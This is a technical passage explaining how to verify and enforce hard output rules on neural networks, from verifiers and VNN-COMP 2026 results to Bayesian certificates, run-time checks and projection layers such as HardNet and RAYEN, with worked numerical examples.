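Swapping $l$ and $u$ gives the upper bound. In the example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The upper bound falls inside the box, so the proof fails. The bound is too loose because it allows both units to equal 1, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

Linear bounds preserve that connection. For inputs from −1 to 1, $h_1$ is at most $(x+1)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. These bounds sum to 1 for every $x$, so $y$ is at most 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

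Splitting the range of $x$ also works. For $x$ from 0 to 1, $h_2$ is zero and plain intervals give an upper bound of 0.5. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. Once a verifier has fixed which units are on and which are off, a ReLU network is a linear function, and standard software can solve the remaining problem exactly. But $k$ undecided units can produce $2^k$ cases. A ReLU network with 300 hidden units, as many as the clinical model has, could have about $10^{90}$ cases.

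A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that breaks the rule, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete: in the example, they could not certify a network that follows the rule. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) notes that exact solvers are often both sound and complete but have not scaled to practical networks, whereas methods based on bounds are sound but often incomplete. The leading tools now combine the two using branch and bound, which computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they are inconclusive, and repeats.

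### How large a network can a verifier handle?

For years the standard test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten rules for the networks in 2017. Checking the rules originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now settle all 186 combinations of network and rule, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved the rule in 139 cases and found a violation in 47.

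The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 problems. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of them.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
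| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image classification (vision transformers) | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The difficulty of a proof evidently depends on more than the network's size, since the largest network was easier to verify than transformers with one two-thousandth of its parameters. It also depends on which operations the network uses and how large a set of inputs the proof has to cover. The VGG16 problems concern small changes to single images, some of them to a single pixel. A clinical rule covers every patient above a cut-off, which is a much larger part of the input space.

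The organisers included 60 problems, chosen for their difficulty, from image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify, and the best tool settled only 38 of them.

One network from the clinical study of Yang and colleagues has about 24,000 weights and eight inputs, which is close to ACAS Xu in scale, so verifying the lactate rule on it is probably feasible today. Its bell-shaped units would require a tool that handles more than ReLU. The average of several sampled networks could in principle be verified too, because it is itself one wide network. Combining 50 of them would give a network with about 1.2 million weights. A proof about the combined network would close the averaging gap for those 50, which separate proofs about each member cannot do.

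Verifiers have bugs, like other software. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a late bug in the last-placed tool, Agate, caused 955. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and it settled 3,108 problems on the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner.

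Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision transformer benchmark, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark can't show whether this is a real advance or an error, because its designers removed most problems with known violations and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

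Rounding can also make a deployed network break a proven limit. Proofs from many verifiers apply to exact arithmetic, but a deployed network computes with a limited number of digits, and the last ones can differ between machines. A network with a proven maximum of 0.999999 might therefore return 1.000001. For the competition, Ladner and colleagues fixed one reference machine set-up and accepted outputs within 0.0001 of a violation as counterexamples, but did not let these overturn another tool's proof. A user can avoid most of the problem by proving a slightly stricter rule than the one they need.

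### Certificates for Bayesian networks

An ordinary verifier takes one setting of the weights, and a BNN has a whole distribution of them. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask how much of the posterior consists of networks that obey everywhere. For a set of inputs $T$ and a permitted set $S$, they define

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(f(x; w) \in S \ \text{ for every } x \in T\big)$$

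The probability is over weights only. The inputs have no distribution, since each network must obey at all of them.

$P_{\text{safe}}$ is stricter than the epsilon of Yang and colleagues, which is measured at one input at a time. If ten equally probable networks each break the rule at a different one of ten inputs, 90% of the probability is permitted at every input, so epsilon is 0.1. But no network obeys the rule at all ten inputs, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero. Conversely, if $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.9, epsilon is at most 0.1, leaving output noise aside.

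Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. They sample a weight setting from the posterior and draw a box around it, so that each weight may vary within an interval. They then pass the input set and the weight box through the network together, using interval or linear bounds. If the resulting outputs all lie in $S$, every network in the box is safe. Repeating this gives a collection of safe boxes $H_1, \dots, H_M$ that don't overlap. For a posterior made of independent bell curves with centres $\mu_j$ and spreads $\sigma_j$, their total probability is

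$$P_{\text{safe}} \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \prod_{j} \left[ \Phi\!\left(\frac{u^i_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l^i_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) \right]$$

where $l^i_j$ and $u^i_j$ are the ends of box $i$ for weight $j$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The method's weak point is that it multiplies probabilities across all the weights. In a network with 24,000 weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of every centre contains 95% of the probability for each weight but almost none of the joint probability. To contain half of the posterior, a single box must extend about 4.2 standard deviations either side for every weight, and bounds passed through so wide a box tend to be loose. The method should therefore work best when the posterior is narrow or the input set is small. Wicker and colleagues report useful bounds, computed in a few minutes,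 for networks with millions of weights, but they mainly apply the method to small changes around a given test point, which is easier than covering a whole region of patients.

Their method requires the permitted outputs to be described by a set of linear inequalities that must all hold, and the outputs on either side of a forbidden box can't be described that way. The method can still be used for a continuous network on an unbroken range of inputs. The network's output can't move from below the box to above it without passing through, so one can bound the probabilities of staying below and staying above separately, then add the two bounds.

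This kind of certificate applies to the approximate posterior that the software found, so any error in that posterior carries over to the certificate. It also describes individual networks, while users usually act on their average prediction. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), by the same group, adds bounds for decisions based on that average. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) cites two extensions by Wicker and others, one to models that feed each prediction into the next and one to systems that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

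Combining models can void a certificate. Suppose two hospitals each hold a network that consists of a single constant, 0.5 at one and 3 at the other. Both avoid the forbidden box, but averaging their weights gives 1.75, which falls inside it. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Kebriaei, 2026) addresses this case, in which sites share fitted models instead of data. The method passes each site's certified weight boxes through the averaging step and counts only the results that a verifier then finds safe.

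Other work keeps the weights fixed and applies the probability to the input or to the verification result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, treat the input as random and compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses random samples to tighten the bounds inside a network. Its result holds only with a stated confidence, but it gives some information on competition problems where exact verifiers reached no answer. A figure of 99% would therefore be the probability of a safe output in the first paper and the confidence in the result in the second.

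| Source of the figure | What "99%" means |
|---|---|
| Clean random checks | At least 99% of inputs drawn the same way obey the rule |
| Epsilon of 0.01 | At every constrained input, 99% of the predicted probability is permitted |
| $P_{\text{safe}}$ | A network drawn from the posterior has a 99% chance of obeying at every input |
| Verification with random inputs | One fixed network obeys 99% of the time |
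| Bounds tightened by sampling | The sampling step gives valid bounds with 99% confidence |

If a verifier replaced the spot checks in rejection sampling, every surviving network would come with a proof, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ would be the fraction of networks that survive. At 0.5, a user would verify about two networks for each one kept. At 0.001, the user would verify about a thousand, and the prior would be worth using if it raised $P_{\text{safe}}$.

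### Repairing a network

When a verifier finds a violation, the user can change the network's weights just enough to remove it. If the output in the earlier example were $y = 2h_1 + 2h_2 - 0.5$, it would reach 1.5 at both ends of the range and break the rule. The output is a straight line on each side of zero, so the rule holds everywhere in the range if $y$ is below 1 at −1, 0 and 1. Lowering both output weights from 2 to 1.4 reduces the maximum to 0.9, and checking those three points proves that the rule now holds.

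The repair also lowers the output at $x = 2$, where no rule applies, from 3.5 to 2.3. If the network had fitted a record there, the repair has made that prediction less accurate. Larger networks have too many straight pieces to list, so a practical repair has to use approximations, or fix the known violations and verify again. Min and Azizan add that editing methods of this sort depend on the network's architecture and generally suit rules that are the same for every input. The lactate rule is not of that type because it applies only to some patients.

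### Training with a solver in the loop

*DeepSaDe* builds the proof into training. Goyal and colleagues train every layer except the last with ordinary gradient descent. For the last layer they use a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver must satisfy the domain rule, and it satisfies the conditions for fitting the records as far as it can.

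The solver has to account for every possible input, so the method computes interval bounds on the values that can reach the last layer and requires the rule to hold for all values within them. Direct links copy the inputs used in the rule, such as a salary, to the last layer so the solver can determine when the rule applies. To save time, the method first tries a few steps in the direction that lowers the loss and calls the solver only if none of them satisfies the rule. After each update of the last layer, the network provably satisfies the rule, and the method keeps the best such version. The next gradient step on the earlier layers invalidates the proof, and the network has no guarantee until the last layer is updated again.

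Goyal and colleagues compared the method with penalties on four tasks, and with an ordinary network on the digits task.

| Task | Result, *DeepSaDe* | Result, comparison | Training, *DeepSaDe* | Training, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses (squared error) | 38.4 | 30.5 | 28 hours | 4 minutes |
| Loan decisions (accuracy) | 80.0% | 80.2% | 7 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Song genres (accuracy) | 80.1% | 82.5% | 1.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
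| Four digits with a minimum sum (all correct) | 6.6% | 23.9% | 63 hours | 54 minutes |
| Sushi preferences (whole order correct) | 11.1% | 4.1% | 4.9 hours | 5 minutes |

*DeepSaDe* trained networks that never broke a rule. The differences in accuracy on the loan and song tasks are within the noise, but accuracy fell sharply on the digit task. On sushi preferences, the solver did better than training with a penalty strong enough to enforce the rule. Training with the solver took roughly 10 to 500 times as long. A day of computing is acceptable for a safety-critical model, but these tasks are small, with 492 records in the loan data and about 41,000 in the largest set.

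The guarantee covers only inputs between the smallest and largest values in the data, which Goyal and colleagues use as limits, so it would not cover a patient with a higher lactate than anyone in the records. A user could set wider limits, but the bounds would be looser and the problem harder to solve. The method also returns a single network, without the spread of predictions that a BNN provides.

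The comparison leaves out correcting the model's answers afterwards, on the grounds that this works only for simple rules. But two of the five rules are that simple. For example, "Deny the loan if the salary is below $5,000 and there is no credit history" can be enforced with one line of code.

### Checking at run time

That line of code is a minimal example of a run-time check. A separate program inspects each output before anyone acts on it and replaces it with a safe fallback if it is forbidden. The check takes almost no computation, works for a network of any size, and covers every input that arises, including those outside the range of any proof.

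The check needs a fallback that is always available and always acceptable. For the lactate rule, the fallback could be "treat" or a referral to a doctor. Referrals take up staff time, but a prior can reduce their number. If patients resembled the 5,000 sampled points, a check on the ordinary network of Yang and colleagues would refer 783 of every 1,000 patients covered by the rule, while a check on the constrained network would refer 136. In both systems, the check alone would guarantee that the forbidden answer is never issued.

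When decisions follow one another, checking only the current one may catch a problem too late to prevent it. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so a check that first triggers braking 30 metres from an obstacle can't prevent the collision. Safe reinforcement learning handles this with a shield, which computes the states the system could reach and switches to a backup policy while a safe way out still exists.

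Min and Azizan object that shielding separates learning from enforcement and often sacrifices performance. The network is trained without the shield, so it can't adapt its other decisions to the overrides, and a typical shield has no gradient to train through. Overrides can also make the output jump, so that a patient just below the lactate cut-off may get "no treatment" while a nearly identical patient just above it gets "treat". If the output is a number, a gentler fallback is the nearest permitted value. A projection layer builds that correction into the network, so training can account for it.

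## How can an output layer make a violation impossible?

Many networks already end in a layer, such as a sigmoid or a softmax, that rules out certain outputs. A sigmoid runs from 0 to 1, and rescaling it gives other ranges. For example, $2.5 + 0.5\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ always lies between 2.5 and 3. These limits hold for every input and every setting of the weights, including the random weights before training, so nobody has to search the network for violations.

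A projection layer also makes violations impossible, and it works for rules that have no ready-made function. It is simplest to build when the permitted set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points contains only permitted points. Intervals, boxes and balls are convex, but the set of outputs on either side of the forbidden box is not, because the line from 0.5 to 3 runs through the box. Sets that aren't convex need other methods.

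### One linear rule

A linear rule on a list of outputs $y$ has the form $a^\top y \le b$, where $a$ and $b$ may depend on the input. The permitted outputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, and $a$ points at right angles to it, towards the forbidden side. If the raw output $y$ breaks the rule, the shortest way back is straight against $a$, because any sideways movement adds distance without reducing the violation. The corrected output is therefore $y - ta$, with $t$ chosen to land on the boundary:

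$$a^\top (y - ta) = b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{a^\top y - b}{\|a\|^2}$$

If the rule already holds, the layer should leave the output alone. A ReLU covers both cases:

$$P(y) = y - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a^\top y - b\big)$$

Min and Azizan give the example of a network with one input $x$ and two outputs, where the first output must be at least $x$ times the second. Here $a = (-1, x)$ and $b = 0$. Suppose that at $x = 1$ the raw output is $(3, 5)$. Then $a^\top y = 2$ and $\|a\|^2 = 2$, so $t = 1$ and the output becomes $(4, 4)$. At $x = 2$ the boundary is different, so the same raw output becomes $(4.4, 2.2)$.

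The case $x = 1$ has the same form as the lactate rule. Suppose the first output is the score for "treat", the second is the score for "no treatment", and the layer is active only for patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate. Scores of $(4, 4)$ are a tie, so a user would require the "treat" score to exceed the other by a margin. With a margin of 1, the layer changes $(3, 5)$ to $(4.5, 3.5)$, and the softmax gives treatment a probability of 73%.

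### Several rules at once

With two or more linear rules, the nearest permitted point generally has no formula, and finding it takes a solver. HardNet, the method of Min and Azizan, uses a different correction that does have one. The rules take the form

$$b^l(x) \le A(x)\,y \le b^u(x)$$

Each row of $A$ defines a weighted sum of the outputs, with a lower and an upper limit. An infinite limit leaves one side open, and two equal limits make an equation. The layer computes

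$$P(y) = y + A^{+}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b^l - Ay) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Ay - b^u)\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}$$

Because $AA^{+}$ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by $A$ shows that the layer lowers any weighted sum that is too high to its upper limit, raises any that is too low to its lower limit, and leaves the others unchanged.

The formula requires that a permitted output exist at every input and that the rows of $A$ be linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. If the rows are independent, a permitted output exists as long as no lower limit exceeds its upper limit. A network with a single output can therefore have one permitted interval per input, and the layer clips the output to it. HardNet can't confine two outputs to a triangle, because the three sides need three rows. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints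 in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, object that the independence condition excludes many realistic problems.

HardNet can move an output farther than necessary. Suppose the rules are $y_2 \le 0$ and $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$, and the raw output is $(0, 1)$, which breaks only the first rule. HardNet keeps the sum at 1 and moves the output to $(1, 0)$, although $(0, 0)$ is permitted and closer. If the true answer is $(-1, 0)$, the error grows from 1.41 to 2. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes an output farther from any permitted point. Nearly parallel rules make HardNet's jump much larger. If the second rule is $0.01y_1 + y_2 \le 1$ instead, the same raw output moves to $(100, 0)$.

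A layer that returned the same permitted answer for every input would also obey the rules, so the range of functions a network can still express matters too. Universal approximation theorems state that large enough networks can match any continuous function on a bounded range arbitrarily closely. Min and Azizan prove that networks with a HardNet layer keep this ability for every target function that obeys the rules, if $A$ varies continuously with the input.

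The idea of the proof is that a nearly correct network needs only a small correction. The target $f$ obeys the rules, so a raw output close to $f(x)$ can break them only slightly. This gives the bound

$$\|f(x) - P(y)\| \;\le\; \big(1 + 2\,\|A^{+}\|\,\|A\|\big)\,\|f(x) - y\|$$

where $\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ can stretch a vector. If the bracket never exceeds $K$, a raw network within $\epsilon/K$ of the target gives a corrected network within $\epsilon$. Nearly parallel rules make $K$ very large, so the raw network may need to be far more accurate than the final answer. The theorem also leaves open whether training will find such a network.

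### HardNet's accuracy

In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on a curve over inputs from −2 to 2, with a different limit on each of four stretches. One comparison method was DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021), which uses gradient descent at prediction time to reduce violations. The table gives the mean squared error for this experiment and two variants.

| Training data | No rule | Penalty | DC3 | HardNet |
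|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 | 1.85 | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Points from the whole range | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 points from the whole range, with limits above and below | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

HardNet never broke a limit, while every other method did in all three cases. It was more accurate only when part of the range had no data, and there the limits themselves supplied much of the answer. The limit stays within 1.25 of the true curve below −1 and within 0.5 above 1, so whenever the raw network broke one of these limits, the correction moved its output close to the true curve. The penalty, as the paper defines it, applies at the training samples, so it had no effect beyond them. A penalty at sampled inputs across the whole range would have been a stronger baseline.

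In another test, a network had to replace a solver for a problem with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, the most constraints that HardNet can take. The solver reached an objective of −14.28, where lower is better, in 1,182 milliseconds. HardNet reached −14.10 in 6.7 milliseconds and DC3 reached −12.57 in 9.6 milliseconds, both without violations. The plain network reached −27.43, but only by breaking every equation. Training took about 22 minutes for HardNet, an hour for DC3 and just over a minute for the plain network.

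The third test was to steer a simulated vehicle past two obstacles, scored so that lower is better. HardNet stayed within the safety limits and scored 519. Networks trained with a penalty or with DC3 scored 480 but broke the limits. A conventional safe controller, which follows a fixed plan as closely as it can, stayed within the limits but scored 948.

### Other routes back to the permitted set

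RAYEN avoids searching for the nearest point by starting from inside the set. Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, find an interior point $z_0$ once, before training. The network then outputs a step $v$, and the layer follows it until the step ends or reaches the edge:

$$y = z_0 + \min\big(\|v\|,\, d(v)\big)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $d(v)$ is the distance from $z_0$ to the edge in the direction of $v$, and it has a formula for each kind of rule the method accepts. If the permitted region is a square from −1 to 1 in both directions with $z_0$ at the centre, a step of $(2, 1)$ ends at $(1, 0.5)$, whereas the nearest permitted point to $(2, 1)$ is $(1, 1)$.

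RAYEN accepts linear and convex quadratic rules, as well as some conditions on cones and matrices. Imposing 1,000 quadratic rules on 1,000 outputs added 8 milliseconds. Tordesillas and colleagues also used it to limit the motor torques of a four-legged robot. The robot exceeded all four kinds of limit in simulation and in reality without RAYEN, but none with it. The permitted set has to be the same for every input, because a new set would need a new interior point. The lactate rule meets this requirement because it permits the same outputs for every patient it covers.

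Soft-radial projection is a variant that never quite reaches the edge. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, first bring the raw output $u$ back to the edge along the ray from $z_0$ if it lies outside, which gives a point $q(u)$. They then shrink the result towards $z_0$:

$$p(u) = z_0 + r\big(\|u - z_0\|^2\big)\,\big(q(u) - z_0\big)$$

The factor $r$ rises towards 1 as the raw output moves away from $z_0$, but never reaches 1. Suppose the permitted outputs run from −1 to 1, $z_0$ is 0 and $r(\rho) = 0.1 + 0.9\rho/(\rho + 1)$. Raw outputs of 2 and 3 become 0.82 and 0.91, whereas clipping would turn both into 1. The layer also changes outputs that were already permitted (0.5 becomes 0.14), so it has to be in place during training and can't correct a finished network.

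Constante Flores and colleagues let the interior point move with the input. Their "safe network" is a linear function of the input, fitted in advance so that it obeys every rule at every input in a stated range. A separate "task network" learns from the data, and the layer blends the two:

$$y = (1 - \alpha)\,y_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{safe}}$$

The layer uses the smallest $\alpha$ that removes every violation. If the task output breaks a limit by $v$ and the safe output clears it by $s$, removing that violation requires $\alpha = v/(v+s)$. With a cap of 1, a task output of 2 and a safe output of 0, $\alpha$ is one half and the result is 1. If the safe output barely clears a limit, even a tiny violation pushes $\alpha$ close to 1, and the task network has almost no effect on the result. The researchers therefore fit the safe network to clear every limit by as much as possible. If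 no linear function satisfies the rules over the whole range, the method has no safe output to blend with, even if permitted outputs exist at every input.

Their largest test, with 1,527 outputs, 452 equations and 1,044 inequalities, was to predict the cheapest way to run a 200-node power grid. The blended network came within 1% of the optimum on average, with no violations, in 2.5 milliseconds. DC3 was 19% off, broke some limits and took 339 milliseconds. The paper's claim that the method is significantly faster than the commercial solver Gurobi holds only for the two largest of the six tasks. On the three smallest, Gurobi found the exact optimum in under a millisecond, while the network took more than two milliseconds.

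DC3 first fills in some outputs to satisfy the equations. If two outputs must add up to 10 and the network predicts 4 for one, the layer sets the other to 6. It then reduces any inequality violations by gradient descent. With a cap of 1, a raw output of 2, a squared penalty and a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining violation. Ten steps leave a violation of 0.11, and no finite number of steps reaches zero. Donti and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation varies with the problem and that gradient descent may converge more or less easily.

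Tordesillas and colleagues tested a version of DC3 with a strong penalty on motion planning, measuring violations as a squared distance from the permitted set. The violation score was 0.00009 on inputs like those in training, but 619 on unfamiliar inputs.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the nearest permitted point by repeated approximation. For a rule $l \le Cy \le u$, it introduces an extra variable $w$ for $Cy$. The pairs $(y, w)$ with $w = Cy$ form a flat surface, and the pairs with $w$ between $l$ and $u$ form a box. Projecting onto either set alone is easy, and the Douglas–Rachford splitting algorithm alternates between them until it converges to the nearest point in both.

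Equations hold exactly, but inequalities hold only to a tolerance because the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds. A user who needs strict limits can tighten the inequalities by more than that tolerance.

| Method | Rules it accepts | Can the rules depend on the input? | Work per prediction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, with no more rows than outputs | Yes | One formula | Exact |
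| RAYEN | Linear, quadratic, cone and matrix rules | No | One formula | Exact |
| Soft-radial | Convex sets with an interior | Yes, with extra work | A formula, or a search along a line | Exact |
| Safe network | Linear | Yes | One formula | Exact within the stated input range |
| Πnet | Linear and cone rules, several kinds of ball | Yes | Repeated projections | Inequalities hold to a tolerance |
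| DC3 | Linear and nonlinear | Yes | Gradient steps | Only in the limit, for linear rules |

Schneider and Kuhn timed several of these methods on one task, dividing money among 11 assets with at most 25% in each. RAYEN took 0.7 milliseconds, their own method 0.8, nearest-point projection 5.8, HardNet 6.9 and DC3 8.4. HardNet was at a disadvantage because the task has 12 constraints (11 caps and one total) but only 11 outputs, so it needed an extra correction.

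### Making a whole region of inputs checkable

*POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) changes a ReLU network so that checking its outputs at the corners of a region covers every input in that region. The region must be convex with flat sides. The method passes the corners through the network and shifts each unit's bias, the constant it adds to its input, until the unit is on at every corner or off at every corner. The unit then stays on or stays off throughout the region. A ReLU network is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, wherever no unit switches on or off, so this network is affine across the whole region. If its outputs at the corners all lie in the same convex permitted set, so do its outputs everywhere else in the region.

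The two-unit network from the previous section shows the method's limits. For inputs from −1 to 1 it computes $y = \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0) - 0.5$, and outputs from 1 to 2.5 are forbidden. The original network never produces a forbidden output on this interval, but the network modified by POLICE always does. POLICE adds 1 to both biases, which turns the units into $x + 1$ and $1 - x$. These sum to 2, so $y$ is 1.5 everywhere on the interval. POLICE only makes the function affine there, and training has to keep the outputs out of the forbidden range, for instance with a penalty at the corners. Lowering the final constant from −0.5 to −1.1 gives $y = 0.9$ everywhere on the interval, and checking the two corners is enough to prove that no violation remains.

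POLICE adds no computation at prediction time, but it made training 1.4 to 6.6 times slower. The number of corners limits how far it scales. A region with a lower and an upper bound on each of eight measurements has 256 corners, and one with thirty measurements has over a billion. The model is also affine inside the region, so it can't represent interactions between measurements there.

If two regions share the same pattern of active units, the network is also affine everywhere between them. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) therefore gives each region its own pattern. It adjusts the weights as well as the biases, solving a small optimization problem that changes the weights as little as possible, because shifting the biases alone is not enough. For example, a unit that computes $wx + b$ with positive $w$ can't be on for $x$ from 0 to 1 and off for $x$ from 2 to 3, since $b$ would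 have to be at least 0 and at most $-3w$.

Ataei and colleagues tested the method on a sine curve that had to stay constant on one interval and below −0.5 on another. The violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, and the error on the rest of the curve rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072. The method requires regions that don't overlap, so it can't enforce the lactate and kidney rules as they stand, because some patients fall under both.

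### Does training still work?

Suppose the cap is 3 and the raw output is 5. The layer returns 3, and it would also return 3 for 5.1, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from this record. Min and Azizan consider this problem rare in practice, because other records in the same batch still change the weights. In a small demonstration, training on one record stalled, and either adding a second record or raising the learning rate fixed this. They also suggest a warm start, in which the network first trains with a penalty for violations instead of the layer.

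How often the gradient vanishes depends on the number of outputs. With only one, it vanishes for every record whose raw prediction breaks the rule. The same happens with the lactate rule, because softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, which the layer holds constant for these records. With a margin of 1, every covered patient whom the raw network would leave untreated gets a treatment probability of 73%, and training on that patient's record can't raise it.

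Some evidence suggests that training through a nearest-point projection hurts performance. On one motion-planning problem, Tordesillas and colleagues found that it gave a cost 11.8 times the optimum. Networks projected only at prediction time, most of them trained with a penalty, came within 2% to 15% of the optimum. This result conflicts with Min and Azizan's complaint that separating learning from enforcement sacrifices performance. The type of layer also matters, since RAYEN came within 1% of the optimum when trained through its own layer.

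Soft-radial projection is meant to keep the gradient from falling to zero. On Schneider and Kuhn's asset task, it achieved a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for nearest-point projection. When they allocated ride-sharing cars to zones, nearest-point projection served 72% of demand, while soft-radial, RAYEN, HardNet and DC3 each served 84%. The gradient still shrinks as the raw output moves farther outside the allowed region. In the example with limits of −1 and 1, the slope is 0.14 at a raw output of 2 and 0.002 at 10.

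The network's raw outputs may also be meaningless, because once an output is past the edge of the allowed region, the training loss barely depends on how far past it is. If a hospital later raises a cap from 3 to 10, a raw output of 50 that used to become 3 will become 10, although nothing in the data supports either value. Penalizing raw violations reduces this risk, but the network probably still needs retraining when a rule changes.

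Satisfying the rules also doesn't make an output good. On their own asset-allocation task, Constante Flores and colleagues found that the safe network alone never broke a rule but missed the optimum by 49%. Blending in the task network cut the gap to 2.4%.

### Projecting a Bayesian network

A BNN can use a projection layer by applying it to the output of every sampled network. Each output then satisfies the rule, and so does their average, because the permitted set is convex. If the model adds noise to its outputs, the layer must come after the noise for epsilon to be exactly zero.

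Clipping distorts the predicted distribution. Suppose the cap is 3 and the raw predictions form a bell curve with mean 3.2 and standard deviation 0.5. About 66% of the samples exceed the cap, and clipping moves them all to exactly 3. The model then assigns a probability of about two-thirds to exactly 3, although the expert said only that the answer was at most 3. Yang and colleagues define a stricter target, which cuts off the forbidden part of the distribution and rescales the rest. This would give a smooth distribution with a mean of 2.67, compared with 2.88 after clipping.

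If every sample exceeds the cap, they all become 3, so the output shows no uncertainty where the model's original predictions break the rule most. A soft-radial layer would spread the samples just below the cap, but their spacing would depend on the choice of $r$.

Like a run-time check, a layer added to a finished BNN can make the output jump at the cut-off. With raw scores of $(3, 5)$ on both sides of the lactate cut-off, the treatment probability would jump from 12% to 73%. An output-constrained prior should make the change more gradual, because it acts on the weights and so also affects predictions for similar patients just outside the region.

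The two methods can work together. If the prior keeps most samples within the rule, the output layer moves fewer of them, so less probability collects at the edge of the allowed region.

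## What if the permitted outputs are curved or in separate pieces?

Projection layers are simplest when the permitted set is convex, but it is never convex when the forbidden region is bounded. Moving far enough in opposite directions from any forbidden output leads to two permitted outputs, and the straight line between them passes through the forbidden one. When the output is a single number, the permitted set splits into two separate pieces, such as the outputs below 1 and above 2.5 in the earlier example.

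If a rule forbids class C and leaves classes A and B, the set of permitted scores is also non-convex, because the rule is satisfied when either A or B outscores C. The lactate rule avoids this problem because "treat" is the only class left.

### Why a continuous network stays on one side

An ordinary network is continuous, so its output can't jump as the input changes gradually. Suppose that such a network $f$ obeys the rule of the forbidden box, for inputs from −1 to 1, but lies below the box at one of these inputs and above it at another:

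$$f(a) < 1, \qquad f(b) > 2.5$$

As the input moves from $a$ to $b$, the output passes through every value between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. At some input $c$ between $a$ and $b$, the output equals 1.75, which is forbidden, so the network breaks the rule. A continuous network that obeys the rule is therefore either below the box at all the constrained inputs or above it at all of them.

The argument also works with several inputs if the constrained inputs form a connected region, meaning that a path inside the region joins any two points in it. For example, patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate form a connected region. If a rule forbade a middle range of doses for these patients, a continuous network would have to give all of them low doses or all of them high ones.

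This can be the wrong answer. If the records show outputs near 0.5 at $x = -0.5$ and near 3 at $x = 0.5$, no continuous network can fit both and obey the rule in between. An output-constrained prior would push the network to misfit one group or to cross the forbidden box steeply between two sampled inputs, where the prior doesn't evaluate the constraint.

A layer that moves each output to the nearest edge of the box could fit both groups, because it can jump. When the raw output rises from 1.74 to 1.76, the corrected output jumps from 1 to 2.5, so two nearly identical patients could get very different answers. Training also has little control over where the jump happens. If a record has the value 3 and the raw output is 1.7, the layer returns 1, and because the gradient is zero, the record can't move the network's output toward the side that fits better.

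With two or more outputs, a forbidden box leaves a single permitted piece with a hole in it. A continuous network can then go around the hole. But a correcting layer that moves every output out of the hole and leaves permitted outputs where they are must still jump somewhere, because the no-retraction theorem from topology implies that no such layer can be continuous.

A posterior over functions can include curves on both sides of the forbidden box until the data make one side much more probable. Suppose two equally probable curves give 0.5 and 3 just outside the constrained inputs. If a new record there has the value 2.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the upper curve becomes about 14 times as probable as the lower one. Anyone who has to act before such a record arrives must still choose a side, because the average of the two curves lies in the box.

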